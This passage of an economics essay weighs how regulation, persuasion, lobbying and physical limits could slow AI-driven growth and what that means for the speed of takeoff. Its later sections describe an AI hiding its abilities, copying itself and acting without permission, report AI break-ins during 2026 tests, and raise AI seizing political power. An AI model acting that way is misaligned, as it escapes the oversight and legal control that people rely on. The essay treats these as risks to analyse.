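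It may also be hard to agree on when the wait should apply. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. In August, Anthropic had publicly put its acceleration at less than a factor of two, but its private central estimate was only just below two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). A wait of 60 to 90 days may also be too short to learn much, since METR needed eleven weeks for its assessment at Anthropic and still described its conclusions as highly uncertain.

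Tadepalli suggests that governments could slow improvements in AI's efficiency instead of its capability. At his central estimate, lowering the return on efficiency research by about 6 percent would keep progress from sustaining itself, though the estimates he combines range from a gain of 9 percent a year to more than a tripling. But cheaper AI benefits everyone who uses it, and a regulator would have to measure efficiency before limiting it.

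## Ways to change the decisions that hold a constraint in place

Congress could create Amodei's proposed waiting period with a single law, and governments could end many existing waits just as easily. New York's legislature could allow robotaxis tomorrow, and a suburb could allow apartments at its next council meeting. If advanced AI could change decisions like these, many bottlenecks would be weaker than they look.

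David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, argues that it could. His 2025 essay "The real AI deploys itself" extends the point about scarce skills from installing AI to every barrier that a new technology meets. Scientists design better experiments, consultants fit a tool into a company's work, salespeople win over hesitant buyers, and lobbyists fight rules. AI that matched the best of them could do all of this on a huge scale, and millions of copies could share whatever each one learned. Firms that still held out would see their competitors pull ahead. Krueger means this as a warning. He thinks people could still choose to keep the barriers, but that it will be too late if such AI arrives before they get serious about it. (All of this concerns AI that people use within the law, and an AI that ignored the law would face different limits.)

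In *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, Teslo describes a dinner companion who expected AI to be "hyperpersuasive" soon, but she doubts that a lack of persuasive skill is the problem. For example, it took 12 years of work to get regulators to accept bone density as a surrogate for fractures in osteoporosis trials. She blames the delay on data scattered among the companies that had run the trials, weak incentives to pay for a result that every competitor could use, and a long, opaque approval process. AI could have combined the data in days, but only after the companies had agreed to hand it over.

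Politics doesn't seem to be short of arguments or lobbyists. Economists have argued for decades that cities should allow more homes. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner et al., 2009) followed 98 issues in Washington and found that policy on more than half of them hadn't changed after four years. More money gave a side little advantage. But human lobbyists differ only modestly in skill, so we can't infer much from this about AI that is far better than any of them.

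### Persuading people who are listening

AI is already more persuasive than skilled people, at least in writing. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, paid participants to discuss British policies with an AI or a person who was trying to change their minds. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics and prepared for about eight hours. AI moved opinions by about 13 points on a 100-point scale, compared with about 8 for the debaters. Letting the debaters practice against the AI didn't close the gap.

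The AI's advantage seems to have come from writing more, and faster. It replied instantly with almost 300 words, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a person, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. Conversations with more checkable claims changed more minds, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. Making many claims may work less well on a regulator, whose staff have the time and the duty to check them.

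AI could also get people to act. In another experiment, each participant could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Professional canvassers raised the average gift by 7 pence, and AI raised it by 21 pence.

Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and its effect on new donations was no longer detectable after four and a half months. A campaign for a law that takes two years to pass would have to keep persuading the same people.

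Participants in these studies were also paid for their attention. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built one and recruited 3,160 registered voters from three American states to use it. After four weeks, the chatbot began arguing against some users' views on a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. It didn't tell them it was trying to persuade them. Other users had an ordinary chatbot for the same eight weeks, and some of them then had one openly persuasive conversation.

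The open conversation moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by 21 percentage points. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved it by 1 point, too little to distinguish from zero, although a broader set of questions showed a slight shift.

The chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4 percent of conversations, and four in ten users never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to encourage it. People who did encounter the argument changed their views only about a fifth as much as those in the open conversation, probably because a passing mention is much less persuasive than a sustained discussion. Users also rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it, so a company that pushed harder would risk losing the audience it wanted to persuade.

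Velez and colleagues kept their instructions restrained and didn't train a model specially for persuasion, so a determined company might be more persuasive. But they chose an issue on which few Americans have firm views, and they expect smaller effects on more polarized issues.

Simon (2026) argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* that the hard part of persuasion is getting people's attention. He cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. That saving is useful to a campaign but far smaller than the fall in the cost of writing code. The AI's side of a conversation costs almost nothing, so most of the remaining cost presumably comes from getting people to listen.

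Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, finds no evidence that AI persuasion is working outside studies, although every campaign and intelligence agency can use the models. Successful covert persuasion would be hard to detect, so the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that it isn't happening. The lack of known successes among ordinary campaigns and charities is stronger evidence, because they would have good reason to publicize them.

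### From an opinion to a law

Even a large change in public opinion may not change a law. In 2013, polls found that about 90 percent of Americans favored background checks for all gun buyers. That April, a proposal to extend the checks got 54 of the 60 votes it needed in the Senate. Senators respond to the people who will vote or donate because of an issue, or run against them, and those people can be a small minority.

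Housing has a similar problem. A plan for 200 apartments might save each future household $3,000 a year, or $600,000 a year in total. Fifty neighbors might each expect their home to lose $10,000 in value, a one-time loss of $500,000. The savings would cover that loss within the first year. But the neighbors vote in the suburb, while most of the future tenants live elsewhere and don't yet know they would move in. To get the plan approved by persuasion alone, an AI would have to convince the neighbors to accept a real loss.

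Finding bargains seems a more promising political use of AI than winning arguments. A developer might, for example, pay each neighbor $10,000 to accept a project. The 1986 vaccine injury fund, which paid families and protected manufacturers, was a similar bargain. Working out who loses, what they would accept and who could pay takes a lot of skilled work, and AI could do much of it. A council must still be allowed to make the deal, and some neighbors will hold out for more.

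How fast a decision can change depends largely on who makes it. An AI adviser that convinced one president or agency head might get a rule changed within weeks. President Trump's order on supersonic flight and Makary's FDA vouchers needed no new law. A legislature can pass a bill in days if most members want to, but otherwise voters may have to replace members first. The next chance to do that in Congress is the November 2028 election, which more intelligent AI can't bring forward.

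### What the AI industry's money bought

AI companies and their investors have already tried to influence these decisions in more familiar ways. Two networks of super PACs focused on AI formed before the 2026 midterms. Super PACs can spend unlimited money on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future started in August 2025 with money from OpenAI's president and investors in the company. Amodei has donated to Public First, which wants tighter regulation than Leading the Future does. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million for or against one candidate, Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had written a bill to regulate AI.

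Bores lost in June, which looked like a warning to other legislators. But Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that he told The Intercept the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". The networks then became much more cautious. By late October, only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races, and Leading the Future still had $34 million in the bank.

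The races that AI super PACs did enter went badly for them. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that most of the Republicans they backed lost too. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, counts the AI and cryptocurrency industries together and reports that their side lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called.

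Most of that $250 million came from the cryptocurrency industry, whose earlier, successful approach the AI networks had copied. Its main super PAC, Fairshake, took credit when Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio lost his seat in 2024. The industry spent $64 million to stop him from returning in 2026, but he won. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) explains how Fairshake could still advertise a success rate of about 92 percent. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were already favored, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

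The money may still have had an effect despite these results, since nobody knows how the candidates would have done without it, and 2026 was a bad year for Republicans generally. Much of a super PAC's influence also comes from legislators' fear of being its next target. That fear evidently has limits, since the sponsors of the SAFE AI Act released their draft a month after the election.

Lobbying has worked better for blocking new rules than for removing existing ones. In 2024 California's governor vetoed an AI safety bill that several large AI companies had opposed, though he signed a narrower one a year later. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, even though lobbyists for some of the largest technology companies had pushed for the ban. This fits Baumgartner and colleagues' finding that, on older issues, defenders of existing policy usually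 had the easier job. It also suggests that AI lobbyists will struggle to remove zoning codes and licensing laws.

### Going somewhere else

A company that can't persuade one government can try another. Binder relies on this when he argues that regulation would slow an automated economy but almost certainly not stop it. If one American state banned robots, the factories would move to a neighboring state. If the United States refused them and China didn't, China would soon have a much larger industrial base, since a two-year lead in an economy that doubles every year means four times the production. Even if both refused, everyone else would still want the profits, and Binder predicts that "someone would say yes."

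Early drug trials show that relocation can work. In Australia, an ethics committee reviews most of these trials, and the company only has to notify the regulator. Based on informal interviews with industry leaders, Teslo reports that sites there can start dosing patients about twice as fast as sites in the United States. Relocation can also help loosen the rules at home. The loss of such trials helped prompt Operation TrialBlazer. But a company that tests its drug in Australia still needs the FDA's permission to sell it to Americans.

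Other technologies have spread much less than Binder's argument might suggest. Some countries approved nuclear power, and France still gets most of its electricity from it. But Italy and Germany closed all their reactors, and nuclear power's share of the world's electricity fell from about 17 percent in the mid-1990s to about 9 percent. France's decision did little for people in California, because electricity isn't traded across oceans.

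Farmers in the United States, Brazil and Argentina grow genetically modified crops on an enormous scale. European farmers grow almost none, though they feed imported modified soy to their animals. In 2018 the EU's highest court extended the strict rules for modified crops to most gene-edited ones. Europe's caution also influenced some of its trading partners. In 2002 Zambia refused modified maize as food aid during a severe shortage, partly because it worried about its exports to Europe.

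Human cloning is the clearest case of restraint. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996 and monkeys in 2018, but there is still no confirmed case of a cloned person, even though the United States has no federal ban. The procedure would be dangerous for the child, very few people want it, and scientists who tried it would probably lose their careers. When the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the first gene-edited babies in 2018, China sent him to prison and tightened its rules.

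Cloning is a poor guide to automated factories because no country would become rich or powerful by allowing cloning. Binder is probably right that restraint is harder to maintain when a rival gains from breaking it. The crops and the reactors suggest a second condition, that the benefits can cross borders. Other countries could buy software and manufactured goods from wherever the factories are, unless their governments blocked imports. A house, a power line or a doctor's visit has to be where the customer is, so permission in another country helps mainly as an example.

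"Almost anywhere" is also too strong for the early years, because a few governments could slow the build-out in many other countries, at least until those countries could make their own advanced chips. A small country that welcomed the robots would still need such chips, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced ones. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022.

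### Emergencies and rivals

Emergencies can remove within weeks constraints that years of argument could not, as they did for wartime ships and Covid-19 vaccines. Germany had no terminal for importing liquefied natural gas when Russia cut its gas supplies in 2022. In May its parliament passed a law that let such terminals skip the usual environmental assessment, and the first one opened in December. But the same crisis barely changed Germany's decision to give up nuclear power, and the last three reactors ran only three and a half months longer than planned.

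An emergency usually loosens rules that keep people from a remedy and tightens rules on whatever caused the emergency. After the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe, Congress passed a law in 1962 that made companies prove their drugs work, and much of today's drug testing goes back to that law. All of Japan's reactors were offline within 14 months of the 2011 Fukushima accident.

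AI could help resolve an emergency or cause one. If AI found a treatment during a pandemic, regulators would be under great pressure to approve the treatment quickly. If AI caused the emergency, they would probably restrict AI just as quickly. Binder mentions that the US government temporarily put export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its release because the model was so good at hacking.

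Rivalry between countries can loosen some constraints and tighten others. Fear of falling behind China is a reason to approve data centers faster, but it is also why the United States restricts chip exports. Nobody can schedule a crisis, but AI can draft laws and test remedies in advance, so that officials have something ready when they are suddenly willing to act.

### When progress creates new constraints

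The more visibly AI changes people's lives, the more reason some of them have to oppose it. By 2026, public anger about data centers and the threat to jobs had become strong enough to affect elections. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow 2026) reports that opposition to data centers helped the Democrats win control of Congress. How much it helped is unclear, because the president's party usually loses seats in midterms anyway, but the super PACs acted as if they believed it had made a difference. Rick Claypool of the watchdog group Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much the public despises the data center build-out.

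Faster progress could make this worse. A worker who loses a job to AI knows what happened and may spend years campaigning about it, while customers who save a few dollars each may not notice. If the losses come within a year or two, people also have less time to retire or retrain before they get angry. New constraints can then appear in industries that had none, as has already happened on a small scale with the ban on automated ports and Illinois's ban on AI therapy.

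This is a problem for Krueger's argument about timing. He expects that when AI systems can do everything his essay describes, the people who want to slow AI will still be catching up. But weaker systems are arriving first, and they have already given opponents a cause, allies in Congress and practice at winning elections. Legislators may therefore restrict AI systems that sell and lobby before those systems are good enough to persuade them not to.

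Visible benefits can also create supporters. Krueger's example is Uber, which broke local taxi laws to expand quickly and soon had customers who would defend it. In 2015 New York's mayor proposed limiting the number of Uber's cars, but he dropped the plan within weeks after the company asked its riders to protest. The city council passed a cap in 2018, after traffic had slowed and taxi drivers' incomes had collapsed. Robotaxi companies could gain the same kind of support from their riders, while a data center has few local customers to defend it.

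## What bottlenecks imply for the speed of takeoff

Slow approvals, cautious buyers and a shortage of power lines seem to suggest that AI will change the world gradually. But some people expect these same obstacles to keep AI's effects small until a system arrives that can get around them. The change would then come suddenly and with little economic warning.

Narayanan and Kapoor, who argue that AI is a normal technology, take the gradual view, and Charles Jones holds a version of it. His simulations with Tonetti show decades of nearly ordinary growth, and he sums them up by saying that growth could explode, "but slowly". He wants people to use the years before then to prepare.

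The best-known case for abrupt change comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned that advanced AI could kill everyone. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), an online debate, he told the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano that he expected economic growth to stay near its usual rate until that happened. He argued that scientists could already design a vaccine in a day and the rest of the delay was bureaucratic, so an AI that did it in an hour would make little difference. He thought a company might have the technology for a true self-driving car and still be waiting for approval when the same technology ended the world.

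Both sides agree that AI affects the economy mostly through things people buy and use, and that permits, trials and habits slow this down. They disagree about two other questions:

- Do limits on selling and using AI also limit building it? On the gradual view they do, because developers need customers' money and learn from real use. On the abrupt view, developers can keep improving AI in their own data centers.
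- Does a stronger AI need the permission that a weaker one lacked? On the gradual view, a better medical AI has to satisfy the same regulator. On the abrupt view, a strong enough AI can persuade the regulator or ignore it.

There is also a middle position. If developers can build powerful AI without selling much of it, but the AI still needs permission to act, then it arrives early and the economy changes only as fast as people allow.

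### Christiano's test

Christiano expects AI to transform the economy before it becomes overwhelmingly powerful. His test is whether world output completes a four-year doubling before its first one-year doubling begins. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19 percent a year. World output now takes about 25 years to double, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, so even Christiano's "slow takeoff" would be faster than any growth the world economy has seen.

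Christiano's reason is that anyone who can build an extraordinary AI could have built a slightly worse one a little earlier, and the worse one would still be worth a fortune. Companies competing for that money would find most of the big improvements early. He argued that if some AI could improve itself enormously in a day, an earlier one would already have done so in a month. Astral Codex Ten reports that he still put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

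Yudkowsky replied that nearly the same technology can have completely different effects. The growth of a nuclear chain reaction depends on how many further reactions each one causes. Over 10,000 generations, the reaction shrinks to about 1/22,000 of its size if that number is 0.999 and grows about 22,000-fold if it is 1.001. The self-improvement loop in AI research has a similar threshold. But a generation of neutrons lasts a tiny fraction of a second, while training a large model takes weeks or months. Crossing the threshold would therefore be much less sudden in AI research, unless AI could improve itself without waiting for a training run.

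| | Growth before AI becomes overwhelmingly powerful | Growth afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Close to the usual rate | Rises over decades, if at all |
| Christiano | At least 19 percent a year for four years | Output doubles within a year |
| Yudkowsky | Close to the usual rate | The economy as people know it ends abruptly |

Ordinary growth today therefore doesn't favor either Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast or Yudkowsky's. Ordinary growth would count against Christiano's view only if it continued while AI became overwhelmingly powerful.

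### Building AI without selling much of it

AI developers don't need permission to sell to the whole economy to fund their work. A tenth of world output is more than $10 trillion a year. If customers in that tenth spent 5 percent of it on AI, developers would receive over $500 billion, which is more than the largest technology companies invested in 2025. Sales for programming and office work might be enough to pay for the next generation of models even if hospitals and builders bought nothing.

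Yudkowsky thought the dangerous system might not need much money. He expected a small team to build it as an odd prototype, like the Wright brothers' plane, while the rest of the industry invested in something else. This looks less likely now that the best models come from companies spending tens of billions of dollars. But a new idea could still spread quickly through existing data centers.

So far, the bottlenecks in medicine, housing and law have barely slowed AI development. Memory chips, electricity and cautious lenders limit it more. This is a weakness in the view that takeoff will be gradual, although a law such as Amodei's waiting period would directly limit building.

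Christiano conceded that a sudden takeoff was very likely if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research and then changed their minds. AI companies haven't refused, so few unused gains have built up in AI research, but they could still build up elsewhere. Suppose AI could raise a country's output by 60 percent, but the country's rules limited the gain to 3 percent. AI would add about 16 percentage points to growth each year if the country dropped all the rules at once and businesses took three years to adapt, but only about 1.5 points if it dropped them one by one over 30 years.

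### Acting without permission

An AI could get past a legal barrier by persuading people to remove it, finding a country without one, or breaking the law. Persuasion has done little so far to change legislators' decisions, and moving abroad works better for factories than for houses. Yudkowsky's scenario depends on the AI breaking the law. He imagines that it hides its abilities, copies itself to other computers and builds molecular-scale machines without permission.

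Models broke into outside computer systems during tests in 2026, so an AI acting without approval is no longer hypothetical. But those break-ins happened entirely on computers, and an AI building new machines would also need materials, equipment and experimental results. It would have to steal, buy or build the equipment. It could bypass the drug regulator, but it would still have to wait to see how cells respond. The abrupt view therefore depends on the physical steps being quick as well as the legal ones being avoidable. Yudkowsky believes the physical steps would be quick, but the slow experimental work in today's laboratories is some evidence against this.

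But an AI may need far fewer physical steps to do harm than to do good. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones points out that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up the risks. For example, a bad actor could use an AI superb at software engineering to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

The same arithmetic that limits the gains from improving one step also makes the losses from damaging it large. Suppose ten equally important steps combine as in Benjamin Jones's model with θ = −1. Making one step ten times as productive raises output by only 10 percent, while cutting its productivity to a tenth of the original level lowers output by 47 percent.

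The comparison assumes that nobody repairs the broken step or finds a way around it. People often do, as when programmers fixed PHP before the feared wave of break-ins. But an attacker doesn't need a license, a clinical trial or the agreement of several departments. In his slides, Charles Jones suggests that the United States could easily justify spending $100 billion on AI safety, about a third of 1 percent of its GDP.

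### Why output may be the wrong measure

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo thinks GDP is a poor way to measure takeoff. He cares most about the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. The AI abilities that bring about that point might differ from those that speed up the economy, and each set would take effect after its own delay. There is therefore no strong reason to expect the point of no return to come at the same time as faster economic growth.

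Kokotajlo argues that AI could shift power before it speeds up economic growth. Speeding up the whole economy might require AI that is cheaper than workers in millions of jobs, as well as new products and factories, while gaining control of a political party might take only one very capable AI that costs a million dollars a day to run. He also notes that European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans by 1700, but world growth didn't really speed up until around 1850. This shows that power can shift first, but that shift took centuries, so it is weak evidence about timing.

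Kokotajlo would look at five things instead of output: whether smaller AI failures come before catastrophic ones, whether the leading systems differ from one another, how worried people are, how many groups are near the front, and how strange the world has become. All of these could give people time to react while growth stays at 3 percent. So a takeoff without economic warning may still come with other warnings.

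Kokotajlo says Christiano wasn't convinced. Christiano expects companies to develop AI products much faster than earlier products, so each generation of AI can affect the economy before a much better one replaces it. This seems right for software that customers can install in an afternoon, but wrong for a drug or a power plant.

Another problem with Christiano's test is that slow construction could make it indicate a slow takeoff even if AI improved very suddenly. In Binder's simulation of the move to full automation, the first doubling of output still takes several years. A four-year doubling would then come before a one-year doubling, but only because robots and power plants take time to build. That order would not show whether people had years to get used to weaker AI.

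### Whether anything would prevent explosive growth

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, reviewed nine objections to the idea that AI could make world output grow 30 percent a year. They thought regulation was unlikely to prevent such growth, because governments would have to cooperate worldwide for decades while each had a strong reason to defect. Training a model to a given level of ability also becomes cheaper over time, which makes a ban harder to enforce. They expect AI regulation to work less like the regulation of nuclear power than like nuclear arms control, which has slowed the spread of weapons but not stopped it. From the 1780s to the 1840s, England banned exports of industrial machinery and the emigration of skilled workers, but smugglers got both out anyway.

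A single country could be enough to speed up world growth. Suppose a country with 5 percent of world output allows full automation and doubles its output every year, while all other countries forbid it and grow 3 percent a year. World growth would be about 8 percent in the first year and 30 percent in the fourth. This assumes that the rest of the world keeps selling the country the chips and materials it needs.

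Regulation could also hold growth down without banning AI. If rules kept people in charge of a quarter of all tasks and the elasticity of substitution were one third, Erdil and Besiroglu's formula implies that automating everything else would raise output at most eightfold. An eightfold rise over 30 years is growth of about 7 percent a year, but if it took less than eight years, growth would average more than 30 percent a year.

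Erdil and Besiroglu also thought that shortages of land, energy and capital were unlikely to prevent explosive growth. The Earth receives about 1,000 times as much energy from the sun as people use, and only about 1.5 percent of habitable land is built up. Even if land use had to rise in proportion to output, output could grow more than 60-fold before the land ran out, which would take about 16 years at 30 percent a year. On capital, China has sustained growth of about 10 percent a year and briefly reached 15, so explosive growth of 30 percent would be twice the record.

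The totals for land and sunlight don't show how fast anyone could put them to use. If Binder's timetable for electricity is roughly right, power supply could hold growth below 30 percent for the first few years but not for decades.

Erdil and Besiroglu consider most of the objections unlikely to succeed, but they put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at only about even. These judgments are compatible because small chances add up. If nine independent objections each had a 10 percent chance of being right, the chance that at least one was right would be 61 percent. The objections aren't really independent, as Erdil and Besiroglu note, so the true total would be lower. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, a shorter version of the review, still lists regulation among the strongest arguments against explosive growth.

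### What economists and AI experts forecast

Most forecasters expect much less than this. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed economists, AI experts, people with excellent forecasting records ("superforecasters") and the general public between October 2025 and February 2026. The median forecast in every group was that American GDP would grow about 2.5 percent a year, slightly above most official projections.

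The survey also asked about a scenario of rapid progress by 2030, in which AI outperforms all freelance programmers and robots can help in any home or factory. Economists gave this a 14 percent chance. Morningstar's *AI Isn't the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect* reports that their median forecast for annual growth by 2050 in that scenario was 3.5 percent, and the AI experts' was 5.3 percent. Economists typically saw an 80 percent chance that growth would fall between 1 and 7 percent. Even at 7 percent, output would take about ten years to double.

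Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), a summary of the survey, gives the economists' reasons, which include slow and uneven adoption, the time it takes to build power plants and data centers, and an aging population. These are good reasons to expect a delay, but they seem less able to explain growth of 3.5 percent two decades after robots became as cheap and reliable as factory workers, unless rules or customers kept most of the robots out.

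One superforecaster, Bayesian Investor, predicted growth of 32 percent a year from 2030 to 2050. That would make the economy about 260 times as large by 2050, compared with 1.6 times as large at 2.5 percent growth.

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) attributes such differences largely to AI researchers expecting human-level AI while most economists don't. But Karger and colleagues found that most of the experts' disagreement about the long run came from different views of what very capable AI would do to the economy, not of how soon it would arrive. Faster progress in AI alone is therefore unlikely to settle the argument. The survey ended before AI development sped up in the summer of 2026, so some of these forecasts may already have changed.

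### How the predictions have held up

Economic growth in 2025 was close to normal, as both Yudkowsky and the gradualists expected. Christiano's approach predicted investment better than Yudkowsky's. Christiano expected enormous investment in AI and chip manufacturing to drive up the prices of inputs, with AI eventually earning and attracting trillions of dollars. Yudkowsky said his own model came close to ruling that out. The IEA's forecast implied that the largest technology companies would invest about $700 billion in 2026, and memory chips and gas turbines are scarce. High investment doesn't guarantee high revenue, and lenders may still pull back, but trillions of dollars no longer look far-fetched.

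The income from AI programming tools grew much faster than Christiano guessed. In 2021 he suggested that Codex, OpenAI's programming model, might start below $10 million a year and double annually, reaching at most $160 million by 2025. Anthropic announced that Claude Code alone had reached a rate of $1 billion a year by November 2025, six months after its general release. Yudkowsky had said that if he bet on a big jump in income, he would pick a lightly regulated industry like this one. However, a market for these tools already existed, as GitHub Copilot had more than a million paying subscribers.

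AI research has changed more than the economy has. One of Christiano's milestones was AI that doubles the speed of AI research as a whole. METR's estimate for Anthropic in October 2026 was close to that, though Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up the same month. Christiano suggested that the next doubling might take six months and the one after that three. If each doubling kept taking half as long as the one before, all the later doublings would fit into a year. That would leave little time for a four-year doubling of output unless construction delays the economic takeoff. If the acceleration continues, the abrupt view's claim that AI can get far ahead of the economy will look increasingly right. Its other claim, that AI can then act without waiting for the economy's slow steps, would remain untested.

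Yudkowsky also doubted that people would react much to powerful AI before it was too late. By late 2026 AI had become an election issue, and members of Congress had proposed letting the government block dangerous models. These proposals aren't law, but they show that people can become alarmed about AI while the economy is still growing at an ordinary rate.

### Ten times the capability and 3 percent growth

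Suppose an economy would normally grow 2.1 percent next year. AI does tasks that account for 1 percent of its spending, and over the year it becomes ten times as productive at them. The length of the tasks AI can complete also grows tenfold, which is about the current yearly growth in METR's time horizons. If θ is −1 and nobody changes jobs, the productivity gain raises output by 0.9 percent, so the economy grows 3 percent.

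| Where observers look | What they see after a year |
|---|---|
| Tests of AI | Models pass many tests that they used to fail |
| Software and analysis | Much more of it, at much lower prices |
| Drug trials, refereeing and security fixes | Longer queues |
| New medicines, houses and power lines | About as many as the year before |
| GDP | Growth within its normal range |

Economists would see nothing unusual in the GDP figure. Households would pay less for software but about the same rent. People who work in AI or who referee papers would notice an enormous change.

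The 3 percent figure would also be a poor guide to the following year. If AI became another ten times as productive at the same tasks, output would rise by less than 0.1 percent. But if it also took over another 10 percent of the economy's tasks and did them ten times as productively as people, output would rise by about 10 percent on top of ordinary growth. Observers could get some warning of such a rise from businesses' trials, new licenses and orders for robots.

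They would have to look for other signs of the abrupt scenario, such as AI research speeding up again, models hiding what they can do, or more unauthorized break-ins. GDP would be an especially slow indicator, because the US government publishes its first estimate about a month after each quarter ends and then revises it for years, while the time horizons METR measures double in less than four months.
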